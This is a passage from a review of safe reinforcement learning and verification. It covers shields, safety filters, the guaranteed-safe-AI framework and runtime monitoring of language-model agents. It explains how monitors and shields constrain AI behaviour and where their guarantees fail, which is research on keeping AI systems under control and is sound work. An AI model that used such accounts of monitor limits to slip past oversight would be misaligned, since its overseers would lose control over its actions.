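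Learning theory can bound the probability that an agent fails in a new environment without using equations of motion. The bound is based on results from a sample of environments, and it requires that the environments used in training and those met in use come from the same probability distribution. Hsu and colleagues describe safety filters with guarantees of this kind. But the shared distribution is also an assumption about the world, and it fails if a delivery robot trained in summer has to drive on snow.

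Both kinds of guarantee therefore depend on an assumption, and the choice between them depends in practice on which assumption an engineer can check. For wind, an engineer can measure the strongest gust at a site and add a margin. Listing everything a pedestrian might do is much harder, so a large sample of recorded behaviour may be more trustworthy there than a hand-written model.

Critics sometimes object that formal guarantees amount to a promise of "absolute safety", which no real system can achieve. Hsu and colleagues reply that a guarantee rules out a specified kind of failure only under stated conditions. Car makers call such conditions the operational design domain, which may restrict a vehicle to certain roads, weather or times of day. This reply answers the objection, but it doesn't make the conditions any easier to establish.

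### The guaranteed-safe-AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) extended the model-based approach to AI in general. Machine-learning researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, and verification researchers, such as Sanjit Seshia, wrote the paper together. Its framework has three parts: a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

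The proposal has much the same ingredients as a shield but on a larger scale, so the same objection applies more strongly. A team can plausibly model a warehouse robot's surroundings, but a world model for an assistant that advises millions of people would have to cover how they respond to its advice, and nobody knows how to show that such a model leaves nothing out. The framework allows probabilistic guarantees, which require less of the model, but someone still has to justify the probabilities.

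A 2026 review by Dantas and colleagues suggests that the goal is still distant for language-model agents. The review covered 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in these agents, and found no system with formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. Runtime monitoring was the most mature approach, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences.

The proposal's influence on shielding is also hard to see. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites it once, to support the statement that reinforcement learning provides no safety guarantees by itself, rather than for the solution it proposes.

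### Different benchmarks, conflicting advice

The two fields also test their methods on different tasks. The first experiments with shielded learners used small simulated worlds. Krasowski and colleagues' table lists grid worlds and cruise control for methods that use automata or theorem provers, and mostly drones, pendulums and other continuous systems for methods from control engineering.

Exact methods work only on small problems. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for computing a complete safe set on a grid at about six continuous variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put it at four. A simulated walking robot of the kind machine-learning researchers use has dozens of variables. A verification researcher can run the robot's physics simulator but cannot get a finite list of possible transitions from it. A machine-learning researcher, in turn, can learn little from a result on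 a 9 × 9 grid about whether a method will work on a robot.

As a result, a builder can find opposite advice in the two literatures. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, agents punished for the shield's corrections settled on worse paths. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield executed.

Krasowski and colleagues tested both choices on a simulated drone that had to hover in place despite disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. When the safety mechanism replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, the results were as follows:

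- **Punishing corrections** led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The punished learners even earned more than the average learner without any protection.
- **Crediting the executed action** lowered the reward. It helped only with a different mechanism, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

Neither result refutes the other, because the tasks, algorithms and corrections all differed. But a builder who reads only one field's papers could easily mistake a result about grid worlds, or about drones, for a general rule.

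The same experiment shows that one study can meet both standards of evidence. All the protected learners avoided violations, as expected from the proof, while the unprotected ones still had some after their training had converged. The learning curves also showed how protection affected learning, and replacing unsafe actions at random worked better on average than choosing the nearest safe action or masking. But the researchers had to compute the set of safe states first, and they write that one step of their method takes too much computation for systems with many more dimensions.

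### Conferences and tools

Shields for circuits first appeared at TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems. Many later papers appeared at conferences on verification, artificial intelligence or robotics, so no single audience saw all of them. The two fields also evaluate work differently. The synthesis competition counts how many specifications a tool solves, whereas a reinforcement-learning paper usually compares average rewards over several training runs. A paper on shielding may need a proof, a working solver and convincing learning curves, as well as reviewers who can judge all three.

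Workshops can bring the fields together more easily. SYNT's *Call for Abstracts* (2026), for an annual workshop on synthesis, limited abstracts to three pages and allowed work already published elsewhere. According to the call, the organisers would judge submissions by their interest to the SYNT community and would not publish proceedings. A machine-learning researcher could therefore present existing work with little effort, but would gain no new publication and would have to appeal to people who already care about synthesis.

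Software has been another obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer write that shielding is well established in theory but little used in reinforcement learning. According to them, Tempest is the only available tool that computes shields for environments with chance. It requires models in PRISM, a language that many reinforcement-learning practitioners don't know. Some related tools can compute a single good strategy but have no built-in way to export every permitted action, which a shield needs. TempestPy appeared nine years after the first shields for learners.

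Better software and mixed conferences would help, but they would not supply the missing models. The table of Krasowski and colleagues is consistent with this. Most of the provably safe learning methods in it use techniques from control engineering, even though control engineers also have their own conferences and terminology. One likely reason is that the equations of motion for drones and pendulums are already known, so a model takes little work to obtain. Another may be that Krasowski and colleagues work closer to control engineering than to temporal logic, which may have affected which methods their search found.

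### Is the gap closing?

The two fields were "mostly isolated", but some of their researchers did work together. Researchers in Austin, Graz and Bremen wrote the 2017 shield paper together. One of them, Scott Niekum, works on robot learning, and several of the others work on synthesis. In 2025 a team from Tsinghua University, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University published the adaptive train shield. The team included Platzer, whose own earlier device had a different name. By then Feng and colleagues could describe "sandboxing" and "shielding" as the common basis of many methods.

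Control engineers' terms are spreading too. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, count safety filters among formal methods. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, explains the various filters as combinations of a monitor and an intervention, as Hsu and colleagues do. It adds practical conditions that are easy to take for granted in a proof, such as recent sensor data and a fallback for when the filter's calculation fails.

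*Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea of a safety filter to conversation. In a hypothetical dialogue, the filter predicts an accident and changes the assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. This would require a model that predicts what a person will do after reading a sentence, which is especially hard to build.

Machine learning has meanwhile become part of verification research. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Schmitt and colleagues presented a neural network that writes circuits, and Cosler and colleagues presented one that repairs them at ICLR in 2023. SemML uses learning to guide its search. In 2026, two large language models solved more competition specifications than the best conventional tools, and SYNT made "neuro-symbolic synthesis", which combines neural networks with formal reasoning, one of its three named tracks.

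Control engineers use learning in a similar way. When a system has too many dimensions to compute a backup policy on a grid, a neural network can learn one instead. Hsu and colleagues describe treating such a network as an "untrusted oracle". The network proposes a manoeuvre, and a separate calculation checks at runtime that the manoeuvre keeps the system safe under every disturbance in the model.

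Using learning in verification seems easier than the reverse. A solver can use a neural network's suggestions even if some are wrong, because a checker rejects the bad ones and they only waste time. A learner that uses a shield depends on the shield's model being correct, and an error in that model can cause an accident.

That also helps to explain why builders of language-model agents have started using verification, since a small model is often enough to enforce an office rule. MENTOR solves a game for such agents, but several other systems only check each call against temporal rules. Machine-learning researchers have so far adopted the specification language and the runtime check more readily than the game solving that sets synthesis apart.

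Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of seven of this new area's nine main claims as "very low", the lowest grade, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. They also identify specification as the bottleneck. Language models increasingly write the formulas that other language models must obey. Although a model checker can reject a circuit that violates a formula, it has no independent way to check whether the formula matches what the rule's writer meant.
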